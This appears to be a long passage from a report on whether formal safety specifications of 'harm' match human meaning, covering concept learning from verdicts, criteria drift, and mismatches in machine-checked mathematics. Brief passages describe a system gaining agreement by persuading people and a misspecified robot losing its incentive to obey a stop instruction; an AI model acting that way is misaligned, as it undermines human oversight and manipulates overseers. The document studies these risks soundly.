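Larger models' concepts are not reliably closer to people's. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 open models which of two things, such as a banjo or a car, was more like a third. Models with extra training to follow instructions gave more human-like answers, but the number of parameters made little difference. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) found that people and models matched less than 25% of the time when they came up with examples of everyday categories in Italian.

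Abstract words are closer to what a safety specification needs. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) gave 21 models words like "justice" and asked for the properties and situations that came to mind, as two earlier experiments had done with people. They sorted the answers into types, such as emotions, social situations and word associations, and compared how often models and people gave each type for each word. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.38, whereas two groups of people would have a correlation above 0.9. Models gave more word associations and fewer emotions than people did. The models were also much more similar to each other than to people, and larger models were not reliably closer to people.

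The gap nearly closed when the team instead had models rate words on 14 given dimensions, such as emotion. The best models' correlation with people came within about 0.1 of the correlation between people, and larger models did better. This task is more relevant to verification, because a learned predicate for harm only has to give the same verdict as a person on each trip, even if its associations with the word differ from the person's. But none of these experiments tested verdicts on whether particular events were harmful, so they are only indirect evidence about how well such a predicate would work.

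### Unusual cases

Suppose a learned predicate for harm agrees with people on 99.99% of ordinary trips and 70% of unusual ones, and one trip in 1,000 is unusual. Overall agreement is then 99.96%, but three quarters of the disagreements come from unusual trips, and a random test of 1,000 trips would include only about one unusual trip. A proof that the robot never does anything the predicate classifies as harm covers every trip in the world model, including the unusual ones, where the predicate is least reliable. A system that searches hard for fast plans may also make unusual trips more common.

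One safeguard is to use several predicates and treat a trip as harmful if any of them flags it. If three predicates each miss 10% of the harms on unusual trips, and their errors are independent, together they will miss only 0.1%. If they all miss the same harms, they will still miss 10%.

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that shared mistakes are a real danger. The paper compares 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. On materials like those in their training data, the best models agreed closely, while the weak ones made different mistakes. On very different structures, nearly all the models performed poorly and had similar representations that left out the same important information. Agreement between models was therefore a good sign only on familiar inputs.

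Convergence thus makes translation easier but makes models less useful for checking each other. If models resemble each other more than they resemble people, as Chlapanis and colleagues found for abstract words, only people's judgments of unusual cases can reveal the mistakes that all the models share. Rane and colleagues expect that machines will need to handle misunderstandings as people do, by continuing to talk and adjusting what they mean as they go.

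## Whether definitions converge through repeated use

Talking things over helps only if the two sides end up closer together. For a specification, the hope is that people correct it whenever it gives a wrong verdict, and that after enough corrections it agrees with them on nearly every case. The second term of the bound, harm despite compliance, would then shrink with use. The usual procedure is a loop:

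1. Write down many candidate definitions of "harm", perhaps with an AI system's help.
2. Find a distinguishing case, on which the remaining candidates disagree.
3. Ask a person for a verdict.
4. Discard every candidate that gives a different verdict.
5. Repeat until the remaining candidates agree on every case.

ARIA's tools for showing people edge cases would help with the second and third steps. Computer scientists have studied loops like this since the 1980s and know fairly precisely when they work.

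### Ten questions for 1,024 definitions

In the best case, each verdict rules out half of the remaining definitions. If the delivery company starts with 1,024 definitions, ten verdicts will leave one, because 2^10 is 1,024. A million definitions would take only 20 verdicts.

In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) worked out how much a learner can find out from different kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks about one case, such as whether a particular trip was harmful. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a whole definition and is either told it is right or given a counterexample. The proposed definition can follow the majority of the remaining candidates on every case. Any counterexample is then a case the majority got wrong, so it eliminates at least half of the candidates. Ten equivalence queries are therefore enough to find the right one among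 1,024.

Membership queries can be much slower, because a case that splits the candidates evenly may not exist. If each of the 1,024 definitions calls exactly one trip harmful, a different one for each definition, then a "no" eliminates only one candidate and the learner may need 1,023 questions. A single equivalence query would be enough, because if the learner proposes that no trip is harmful, the counterexample is the one harmful trip, which identifies the definition.

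Counterexample-guided program synthesis uses a similar loop, with a verifier in place of the person. A learner proposes a program, and the verifier looks for an input on which the program violates the specification. The learner then proposes a program that handles this input and all the earlier ones. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) treats this method and Angluin's as members of one family. In another member, the learner submits its current candidate and receives a different candidate that fits the same examples, plus an input on which the two differ. Such loops are sure to finish if there are finitely many candidates and each answer adds information, but they may go on forever if there are infinitely many candidates.

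Jha and Seshia assume that every answer is correct. A verifier can come close to meeting this assumption because it has the specification, but we have no specification of harm. Someone would instead have to read a definition of harm and think of a trip it gets wrong. Expert reviewers failed at a much easier version of this task when they approved a specification that an empty list satisfies. Angluin already doubted that human experts could answer equivalence queries correctly.

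People also get single cases wrong. If each verdict has an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The rest of the time, the loop throws out the right definition and never reconsiders it. Asking five people each question and following the majority cuts the chance of any wrong verdict across the ten questions to about 1.2%. This takes 50 answers instead of ten, and it doesn't help if all five people overlook the same kind of injury.

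### Learning from random cases

Angluin replaces an equivalence query with cases drawn at random, which the expert classifies. The expert has to classify more cases, but nobody has to work out which ones to ask about.

A standard bound says how many verdicts are enough. Call a candidate bad if it disagrees with people on more than a fraction ε of trips. The chance that it agrees with them on m random trips is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). With N candidates, the chance that any bad one survives is at most N × e^(−εm). Keeping this below δ requires

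**m ≥ (1/ε)(ln N + ln(1/δ)).**

For N = 1,024, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 100 × (6.931 + 2.996), or 992.7, so the company needs 993 labelled trips. It can then be 95% confident that any surviving definition disagrees with people on at most 1% of trips. Doubling the number of candidates adds only about 69 trips, but getting the error down to one in a million would take about 9.9 million trips.

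Random trips can also reveal a mistake that all the candidates share, which comparing the candidates with each other cannot do. If every definition is wrong about the same 1% of trips, the 993 will almost certainly include at least one of those trips. All the candidates then fail, and the company knows that its list is inadequate.

The bound depends on three assumptions. The test trips must be independent draws from the same population as the trips the robots will make later. People's verdicts must be correct and must not change. And at least one candidate must match people's verdicts, or the test may eliminate every candidate.

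Even when all three hold, 1% can be a poor standard. In the earlier example, someone came to harm on 20 trips in 10,000. A definition under which nothing is harmful disagrees with people on only 0.2% of those trips, so it easily meets the standard. It would also have about a 14% chance of agreeing with all 993 verdicts, since that is the chance that a sample of that size contains no harmful trips.

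The first assumption fails when a system searches for plans that score well. Suppose the surviving definition is wrong only about trips that take blind corners at full speed, which make up 1% of ordinary trips. If the company retrains its robots to deliver faster and half of their trips now take blind corners this way, the definition is wrong half the time. More generally, if retraining makes no kind of trip more than k times as common as before, the error rate is at most kε. A quantilizer that picks at random from the fastest tenth of plans keeps k at 10, but there is no useful limit on k for a robot that always picks the fastest plan.

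The company could label a new sample after each retraining. Each round that exposes an error eliminates at least one definition, so if the list of definitions is finite, the errors must eventually stop. On real streets, some of those errors would injure people, so it would be better to find them in simulation, which requires a world model good enough to produce them.

### Asking people about programs

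Programs are a good test case for the loop, because a computer can run the candidates and show where they differ. In Lahiri's example, a request to remove duplicates from a list, one question is enough to settle which of the two readings is meant.

Lahiri also describes a way to test a specification before anyone has written the program. It starts from examples of inputs with their correct outputs. The specification is sound on these examples if it accepts all of them. The tester then replaces each correct output with wrong ones, and the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects measures how complete it is. This test catches the specification that reviewers had approved, because it accepts an empty list in place of the right answer. In the same evaluation, automated tests found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent. (Mathematicians have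 a further test, which is to prove consequences of a definition and see whether any are absurd.)

The delivery company could do the same with recorded trips by altering harmless ones until people call them harmful. The result would depend on who chose the alterations. If the engineers changed only the force of contact, the 50-newton rule might get a perfect score, and nobody would learn that it doesn't count frights as harm. Lahiri therefore wants the altered outputs to resemble mistakes that people and AI systems really make.

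TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research, uses a language model to write several programs and tests, then runs every test on every program. Each test splits the programs into those that pass and those that fail, and its score is the size of the smaller group divided by the size of the larger. An even split scores 1, and a test that all the programs pass scores 0. TiCoder shows the highest-scoring test to the user, who says whether it is right. TiCoder then drops the programs that are inconsistent with the answer.

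Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried this with 15 programmers. Each did three tasks, using a different assistant for each. The first assistant showed five programs, one of them correct. The second began by asking whether two tests should pass or fail, and the third by asking what each test should output. The programmers' final answers were correct 40% of the time with the first assistant, 84% with the second and 64% with the third. Only the improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant.

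Lahiri cites this result as a study of professional developers, but at least nine of the 15 were academics. Each percentage is also based on only about 15 answers. More importantly, the researchers had decided in advance what each program should do and explained it to anyone who asked. The experiment therefore shows that good questions help people recognise a correct program, but not that questions help people work out what they want, which is the harder problem with "harm".

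The difference between the second and third assistants matters for the design of such questions. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with the output 0 correctly approved it. When the assistant asked for the output instead, half the participants said 3. After such a wrong answer, TiCoder discards the correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that users need to be able to skip a question.

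A larger test used a correct program instead of people to answer the questions. GPT-4, then a leading model, wrote 100 programs for each of 427 Python problems. A program picked at random was correct 67% of the time. After one pass-or-fail question, TiCoder's top choice was correct on 82% of the problems, and after five questions, on 84%. But on 13% of the problems, none of the 100 programs was correct, and no number of questions could have helped, because the questions only help choose among programs already written.

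### Repairing a concept in conversation

People usually try to explain what they meant after they see a result and notice that something is wrong, rather than starting with a list of definitions. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) describes this process in enough detail that designers could build software around it. In its example, a person asks a system to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The system adds bright colours and cartoons, but the person had imagined bold shapes and less text, which also fits the request.

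Each side's current reading of a concept is called a frame. It lists the attributes that matter, such as colour and amount of text, and the values they should have. It also covers how the attributes depend on each other, which combinations are allowed, what to aim for, how much each attribute counts and the broader idea that connects them. Two people who agree that text matters may want different amounts of it, or disagree about whether it matters more than colour.

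A move is anything one side does to reveal, change or test a frame. Some moves change the information available ("this will hang in a school hallway"), some change how the partner reasons ("imagine a child seeing it from across the room"), and some edit the frame directly ("readability counts more than novelty").

A sequence of moves can repair a misunderstanding. In one of the paper's examples, a teacher wants quiz questions about the important parts of a text, and the system's questions miss the point:

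1. The system shows what it treats as signs of importance, including how often a name occurs and where a sentence stands.
2. The teacher removes the frequency of names.
3. The teacher asks what a student would need to understand to solve a new problem, and the system adds cause and effect to its list.
4. The teacher gives cause and effect more weight, and the system writes new questions.

The exchange ends when the remaining differences no longer matter for the task.

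So far the evidence for this framework is theoretical. Subramonyam and colleagues drew on psychology research and more than 200 hours of discussion among themselves. The quiz example and two others reinterpret problems that users of existing systems had reported, and no one has tested whether the proposed repairs would have solved them. The paper also acknowledges that the frame a system displays may differ from what drives its output. If a robot displayed "fright" among its signs of harm, a proof could cover the displayed text without showing that fright affects the robot's planning.

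For a poster, it is sensible to stop when the differences no longer matter, because the teacher or client can inspect the poster. But a specification has to hold for trips that nobody will inspect, and a difference that is harmless today may matter once the robots drive faster.

### Experiments with and without people in the loop

Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025), in *Agile Deliberation*, tested something close to this with users. They first interviewed five content moderators, who must decide whether images fall under vague headings. The moderators usually refined their definitions by looking for borderline images, which were hard to find. The resulting system first splits a concept like "healthy food" into smaller ones, such as fresh fruit on one side and fried fast food on the other. It then shows borderline images, such as salads with creamy dressing. The user labels them and can explain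 why ("a light drizzle" is acceptable). The system then rewrites the definition in several ways and keeps the version that best matches all the labels so far.

In 18 sessions of an hour and a half each, the image classifiers from this process scored 7.5% higher than those based on a definition that an AI system had broken down by itself. The measure was F1, which penalises both missed and wrongly included images. The classifiers also scored a little over 3% higher than those based on definitions that users refined by hand. Participants reported understanding their own concepts more clearly. This is good evidence that borderline cases help one person define one concept over an afternoon, but a specification of harm needs many people to agree and has to stay right for years.

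The results are much worse when language models run the loop alone. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, gave 20 concepts, including friend, game and expert, a simple starting definition each. In each of 50 rounds, one model looked for a counterexample and another repaired the definition. Accuracy, as judged by Claude Opus 4.5, rose slightly in the first two rounds and then levelled off. The definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, mostly by adding special cases. The share of counterexamples that were valid fell from 48% at the start to 9% by the end.

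An invalid counterexample does damage because the next model repairs a fault that isn't there. Some definitions also went back and forth. In a shorter run that used only Claude Opus 4.5, the condition that an expert must understand principles, not just know facts, was added and removed about four times per chain. Showing the models the full history so far didn't help.

Drucker and Mahowald also asked five people, all philosophers or linguists, to judge 60 of the counterexamples. The five accepted 32% on average, whereas the AI judge accepted 60%. For example, the AI judge counted children's make-believe without fixed rules as a game, but four of the five people did not. If the models had been defining harm, an AI judge that accepted so many counterexamples would have kept changing the definition in response to objections that people reject.

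People's verdicts differed too. Pairs of human judges scored between 0.10 and 0.38 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They were judging whether a counterexample defeats a definition, which is harder than saying whether someone was hurt. Still, the simple form of the loop treats one person's answer as final, and with this much disagreement the surviving definition would depend on which person answered.

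Some of the models in the 50-round experiment were already old at the time, and newer ones may find better counterexamples. The two experiments differ in many ways, so they don't prove that human verdicts caused the difference in results. They do suggest keeping people in step 3 and stopping when the counterexamples get worse.

### Rules that agree so far

Philosophers have a more basic doubt about learning a concept from cases. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, convinced that this continues the series in the same way. The pupil's earlier answers fit both the rule "add 2" and a rule that switches to adding 4 after 1,000.

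Saul Kripke sharpened the example in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Let "quus" be an operation that gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit both operations. Kripke argues, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that no fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus, so the problem is not only a shortage of data.

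The bound for random cases was as low as 993 verdicts only because someone had already reduced the possibilities to 1,024. With 10,000 possible trips, there are 2^10,000 ways to divide them into harmful and harmless. Using that number for N raises the bound to about 693,000 verdicts, far more than there are trips. Without a shortlist, a verdict on one trip implies nothing about the others, so the only way to learn which are harmful is to ask about nearly all of them.

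One reply is that learners should prefer simple rules, which favours plus over quus. This works less well for harm, because the wrong rule may be the simpler one. "Contact force above 50 newtons" fits every trip on which nobody was startled, and it is shorter than any definition that also covers frights.

A better reply starts from Kripke's own answer, that a community counts someone as meaning plus if their answers agree with everyone else's. If the community's verdicts set the standard, anyone who suspects quus can check by asking what 68 plus 57 is. Similarly, once a company has thought of the startled pedestrian, a panel can settle whether that counts as harm. The philosophical doubt is therefore no reason to stop collecting verdicts, though it does undermine any claim that the collection is complete. The hard part is finding the cases on which plausible rules give different verdicts,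 and the verdicts collected so far don't show which cases those are.

### When behaviour is the evidence

Learning from what people do, instead of what they say about cases, has a similar problem. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that any behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it. For example, the same actions fit a person who pursues a goal perfectly and a person who has the opposite goal but always chooses the worst way to achieve it. They also argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't identify the right combination.

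The observer who misread Alice's taste in coffee made an error of this kind, and allowing for her false beliefs corrected it. Making that correction requires assumptions about how people think, which the behaviour itself can't supply. Asking people for verdicts avoids part of the problem, because a panel that says a trip was harmful has answered the question directly, and nobody has to infer its members' goals from how they act. But the panel may still lack relevant facts, such as an injury that appeared the next day.

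Another response is to make the person an active teacher. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and a robot play a game with a shared payoff, but only the person knows the reward function that determines it. The robot therefore has a reason to learn the function, and the person has a reason to choose informative actions.

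In an example from Russell, a person makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. A robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 53 cents to the person and a staple 47 cents. If only the person's own items counted, two paperclips would be the best choice, worth $1.06 against $1.00 for one of each. But the robot would then conclude that it should make 90 paperclips, for a total of 92 × $0.53, or $48.76. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, and the total is $51. The person gives up six cents on the first two items to show the robot that the two values are close.

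A robot that assumes people always do what is best at that moment would miss part of this message, and might conclude that the two values are exactly equal. Teaching works best when the learner knows it is being taught. For specifications, this is a reason to let people choose some of the cases. A resident who has seen a robot startle someone can report it at once, while a random sample may need thousands of trips to include such a case.

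The game assumes that the person knows the reward function, that it never changes and that the robot's list of possible reward functions includes it. If every function on the list values only speed and contact force, no demonstration can teach the robot that frightening someone matters. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that errors in the list can also remove the robot's incentive to obey an instruction to stop, since the robot may calculate that it has nothing left to learn. TiCoder has the same problem when the right program is missing from its candidates, but the consequences are worse for a robot. Leaving some probability for "none of the above" would help, but someone still has to decide what the robot should do in that case, and the obvious choice is to stop and ask if there is time.

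### Criteria that change along the way

People often discover what they want by looking at examples. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes users who wrote criteria for grading a language model's outputs. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade some outputs before they could state their criteria. Five participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants had required every item in a list to be a proper noun, but after seeing the model's outputs, they wanted only most of the items to be proper nouns.

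This breaks the bound's second assumption, that verdicts stay the same. The simple loop permanently discards any definition that a verdict rules out, but a definition discarded in March may be the one that fits the person's view in September. An easy remedy is to keep all the candidates and verdicts, let people revise old verdicts, and have a computer recheck every candidate. Agile Deliberation already scores its rewritten definitions against the whole record of labels.

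It is harder to know whether a change is an improvement. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that people who had seen outputs were more likely to add criteria about formatting and readability, while some of their other concerns became less common. They may have learned what matters to them, or the examples may have drawn their attention to whatever was easiest to see. The study doesn't establish how much of the change came from each. Similarly, a panel judging harm from hours of video may start to care more about visible harms, such as collisions, than about a sleepless night after a fright.

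Standards also shift over longer periods. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes on AI models that had not changed. The same voters judged them more harshly as time went on, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. The paper attributes this to people judging each model against the others they have used, which kept improving. The same could happen with delivery robots. If most of them learn to slow down at corners, people may start to call a near miss harmful that they would have dismissed before.

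*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) uses a method that could separate a change in the judges from a change in the system. Each researcher rated AI-written ideas in two rounds, along with a control idea that stayed the same. If someone's rating of the control fell by one point, the analysis added a point to that person's second-round ratings of the AI ideas.

The delivery company could include the same 200 old recordings in every annual review. If the panel calls 8 of them harmful one year and 14 the next, its standard has become stricter, and the company has to update the specification and the proof. If the standard keeps changing, the definition never becomes final, but it can stay close to the standard if the company revises it faster than the standard changes.

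### When the learner changes the teacher

Agreement can also grow because people adapt to the machine. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, some participants relaxed their rule about proper nouns after seeing what the model produced. Subramonyam and colleagues observe that users of current systems often have to change their language until the system does what they want. They also point out that both sides may end up with an interpretation neither held at the start. This may be welcome when someone is designing a poster, but agreement about what counts as harm could also grow because people had got used to being frightened.

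The loop lets a system influence people in several ways, even if nobody intends it. The system chooses which cases people see and in what order. Agile Deliberation also explains why each image is borderline and shows the classifier's verdict and reasons next to the user's label. This may help people notice something they had missed, or persuade them to agree with the classifier. Training a system to maximise agreement rewards persuasion, because changing a person's mind raises the score as much as correcting the system's definition does.

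In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the payoff depends on the person's actual reward function, which the game holds fixed, so the robot gains nothing by talking the person into a different answer. This is the right incentive, but nobody can observe that function, so real training has to use the verdicts people give. Fixing the standard early would also make every later change of mind an error, including those that come from learning that a seemingly harmless practice injures people.

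Experiments could measure this influence. The company could give two groups the same 40 borderline trips in opposite orders and compare their final definitions. If the definitions differ more than those of two groups that saw the trips in the same order, the order has affected the result. The company could also hide the system's verdicts from some panel members, and each year bring in people from a town that has no delivery robots. If residents call 8 of 10,000 trips harmful and the newcomers call 20 of the same 10,000 harmful, the two groups apply different standards. The residents may have learned that most frights pass quickly, or they may have grown used to something they shouldn't have to put up with. To find out which, someone would have to give the residents the newcomers' reasons and see whether they change their minds.

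## Whether exact statements match their intended meaning: evidence from computer-checked mathematics

Mathematicians rarely face a disagreement like the one between the residents and the newcomers. Anyone who knows what a prime number is will agree that 91 isn't one once they notice that it is 7 times 13, and the standard for being prime doesn't change. If formal statements often fail to match their intended meaning even in mathematics, specifications of harm will probably fail more often, but if such failures are rare, mathematicians' methods may be worth copying.

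There are many recent cases, because AI systems now do a lot of autoformalisation, which means translating ordinary language into a formal language such as Lean. *Aligning Information Theory and Formal Verification* (2026) calls the task of matching formal definitions to the intended mathematics "the alignment problem".

### Two misstatements

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard shows how easily someone could misstate this theorem. His two lines of code state that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

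Lean accepts these lines as a well-formed statement but will never accept a proof of it, so anyone who tries to prove the theorem will discover the mistake. A disproof would be more dangerous, because it takes only one line and someone could carelessly announce it as a refutation of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Karazoupis constructed a misstatement that does have a proof. The Goldbach conjecture says that every even number from 4 up is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the version for even numbers n from 6 up and odd primes p and q. A faithful formal statement would require p + q = n. The misleading one requires only that subtracting n from p + q gives 0. In ordinary arithmetic the two conditions are the same, but subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at 0:

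a ∸ b = max(a − b, 0).

The result is therefore 0 whenever p + q is at most n, and the primes 3 and 3 work for every target.

| Target n | Ordinary 6 − n | Lean's 6 ∸ n | Does 3 + 3 equal n? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 8 | −2 | 0 | No |
| 20 | −14 | 0 | No |

The theorem passed all six kernel checks (a kernel is the core program that checks each step of a proof), and this was correct because the theorem is true as written. Karazoupis then tested the pair 3 and 3 in ordinary arithmetic on 999,998 even targets, which matches the count of even numbers from 6 to two million. The pair was wrong for 999,997 of them.

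The Fermat misstatement is too strict. It forbids a solution that mathematicians never meant to forbid, and people can detect the mistake because every proof fails. The Goldbach misstatement is too permissive, so a proof can succeed without revealing the mistake. Karazoupis designed the Goldbach misstatement to mislead, so the experiment shows that such an error can pass the checks but not how often this happens.

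### How much there is to read

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean code, and claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer wrote in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By mid-November, Buzzard had reported on Xena that 290 of the results came with Lean code, and that in about 38 of these the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

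OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, so these 38 are not mistranslations. But for one paper in eight, "comes with Lean code" does not mean "Lean has checked the main result". Buzzard has no reason to think that the other papers would fail a proper check, but at the time nobody had systematically done one.

A formal statement can differ from its source by a single condition. *LeanReviewBench* (2026), a set of cases for testing how well AI systems compare formal statements with their sources, mentions an OpenAI paper about simplicial complexes, which are shapes built from points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts. The paper requires the complex to be two-dimensional, but the formal version omits this condition, as OpenAI acknowledges in its notes. Omitting a condition can make a claim stronger or weaker. Removing "in the park" strengthens "every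 dog in the park is friendly" but weakens "some dog in the park is friendly". *LeanReviewBench* counts both kinds of change as misalignment.

The collection labels 110 of its 197 cases as misaligned. This proportion is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the cases had come up in formalisation work rather than being sampled at random. None of these sources gives a reliable overall rate.

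Checking a formal statement may also require reading the definitions it depends on, which can be much longer than the statement itself. Lean's main library, Mathlib, contains definitions that human experts have checked, but it lacks many that advanced theorems need. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

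The classification of finite simple groups is a similar case. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. According to the theorem, each one either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof. The file with the theorem's statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code, of which about 5,600 contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

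Buzzard thinks the proof by Axiom's system is the best evidence that the statement is correct. If the code described one of the sporadic groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and no proof could exist.

This reasoning works for errors that make the list too short, but not for those that make it too broad. Suppose the list had a single entry, "any simple group with fewer than 10^54 elements", in place of the 26 exceptions. The largest sporadic group has about 8 × 10^53 elements, so the theorem would still be true and a proof could still pass, but the theorem would no longer identify the exceptions. A reader would notice a mistake this crude, but might miss a subtler one in 5,600 lines.

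### Checking the statement of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is far longer, at 17 million lines, but its statement was much easier to check, and nobody had to read the proof to do so. Experts had already vetted the version of the statement in Mathlib, so it remained to check that Alpöge's code proves exactly that version. According to the Lean community blog, the community put the statement in a separate file that imports only Mathlib, so that the comparison tools could match the theorem against it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that all 8,322 Mathlib files in the build were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies. Without that check, someone could have changed what the statement means by altering a definition it uses, without changing its text.

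A reader can also test a statement by removing its clauses one at a time. The Riemann zeta function, ζ, is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis says that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Without the word "other", the statement would be false. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* applies this test to the whole release, which also covers relatives of ζ called Dirichlet L-functions. The release takes its statement about ζ from Mathlib but has its own statements about L-functions. In two of these, a strict inequality excludes some of the zeros, including many with real part 0. Changing "greater than 0" to "at least 0" would make the statement false.

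Removing a clause shows which cases it excludes. Someone still has to judge whether mathematicians intend to exclude those cases, which is manageable for a statement of about 20 lines.

### A correct theorem with a different proof

A formal statement can match the intended theorem even if the formal proof does not match the written one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that people call autoformalisation. In the first, the theorem's formal statement already exists, and the AI system only has to find a proof that Lean accepts, using the written proof as a guide. In the second, the system has to translate a whole text faithfully, including every definition, lemma and argument.

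Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true theorem to write in Lean. The theorem says that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, but p(0) is 1. Instead of translating this argument, ChatGPT found the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Lean therefore confirmed the theorem even though the written proof was wrong.

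They found similar differences in a much larger result, OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists this result as "forced blowup" because an outside force acts on the fluid. One lemma in the written paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean code uses the first m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

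Bastounis and colleagues claim only that the Lean code doesn't show the written proof to be right, not that the proof is wrong. The differences don't cast doubt on the theorem that Lean checked, because Lean's proof uses its own lemmas, which are sufficient. But anyone who wants to reuse the stronger lemma from the paper has to check it separately.

Cole (2026) reports in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update* that Leonardo de Moura, a cofounder of the organisation that develops Lean, makes the same distinction. De Moura considers mistakes in stating a problem serious, but is less concerned about differences in a proof's argument.

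Cole's article also reports that a group led by Martin Vechev at ETH Zurich found inconsistencies in AI-written mathematics from OpenAI, Axiom and other sources. The group built a system called HumanLean to produce formal versions that are easier for people to read. It formalised nine papers, and human reviewers found no mismatches. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If 28% of papers formalised in this way had a mismatch, a random sample of nine would contain none about 5% of the time.

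The distinction also matters for safety. Suppose a company publishes a machine-checked proof that its delivery robot obeys a rule, along with an explanation that the brakes alone are enough. The proof might depend on a speed limit too. If engineers trust the explanation and raise the limit, they lose the guarantee without realising it.

### The limits of automatic translation

AI systems could take over some of the work of checking statements, but their record is poor so far. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Other AI systems did most of the checking for faithfulness. In its paper, Meta claimed success for 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, one of the Lean users whom Bastounis and colleagues quote, could not find a single one that had been translated without a fatal error.

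In *Paper2Lean* (2026), the formal versions of 20 papers all passed Lean's checks with no gaps, but the system's developers still corrected them by hand before release. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) counts a formal statement as faithful only if Lean accepts it and two AI models from different families agree that it matches the source. The second model can catch the first one's mistakes, but not when both misread the statement in the same way.

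Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system, however capable, can always translate faithfully. In their example, an author gives an equation with a number n and some unknowns, and defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and says that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This statement makes sense only if N exists, even though the algebra looks trivial.

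The equation x + y = n has a solution for every n, namely x = n and y = 0, so N, the smallest n without a solution, does not exist, and neither does r. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses this function gives N the value 0 and r the value 1, and Lean accepts the theorem. As in the Goldbach example, a default value replaces something that doesn't exist.

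For equations with enough unknowns, no program can determine in every case whether N exists. This is harder than the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop, and no program can solve even that in general. So no translator can correctly decide, for every text, whether a faithful translation is possible.

This is a worst-case result, and its practical importance is easy to overstate. A translator can refuse to use N until someone proves that N exists, which is usually easy for ordinary definitions. Human mathematicians have no known way around the limit either.

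*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) gives a simpler argument that applies to every automatic check of meaning. To check that a formal statement S expresses an informal question Q, a program needs a formal version of Q, S′, which someone has to write. Someone then has to check that S′ expresses Q. The process either continues forever or ends when a person judges that some formal text means what it should.

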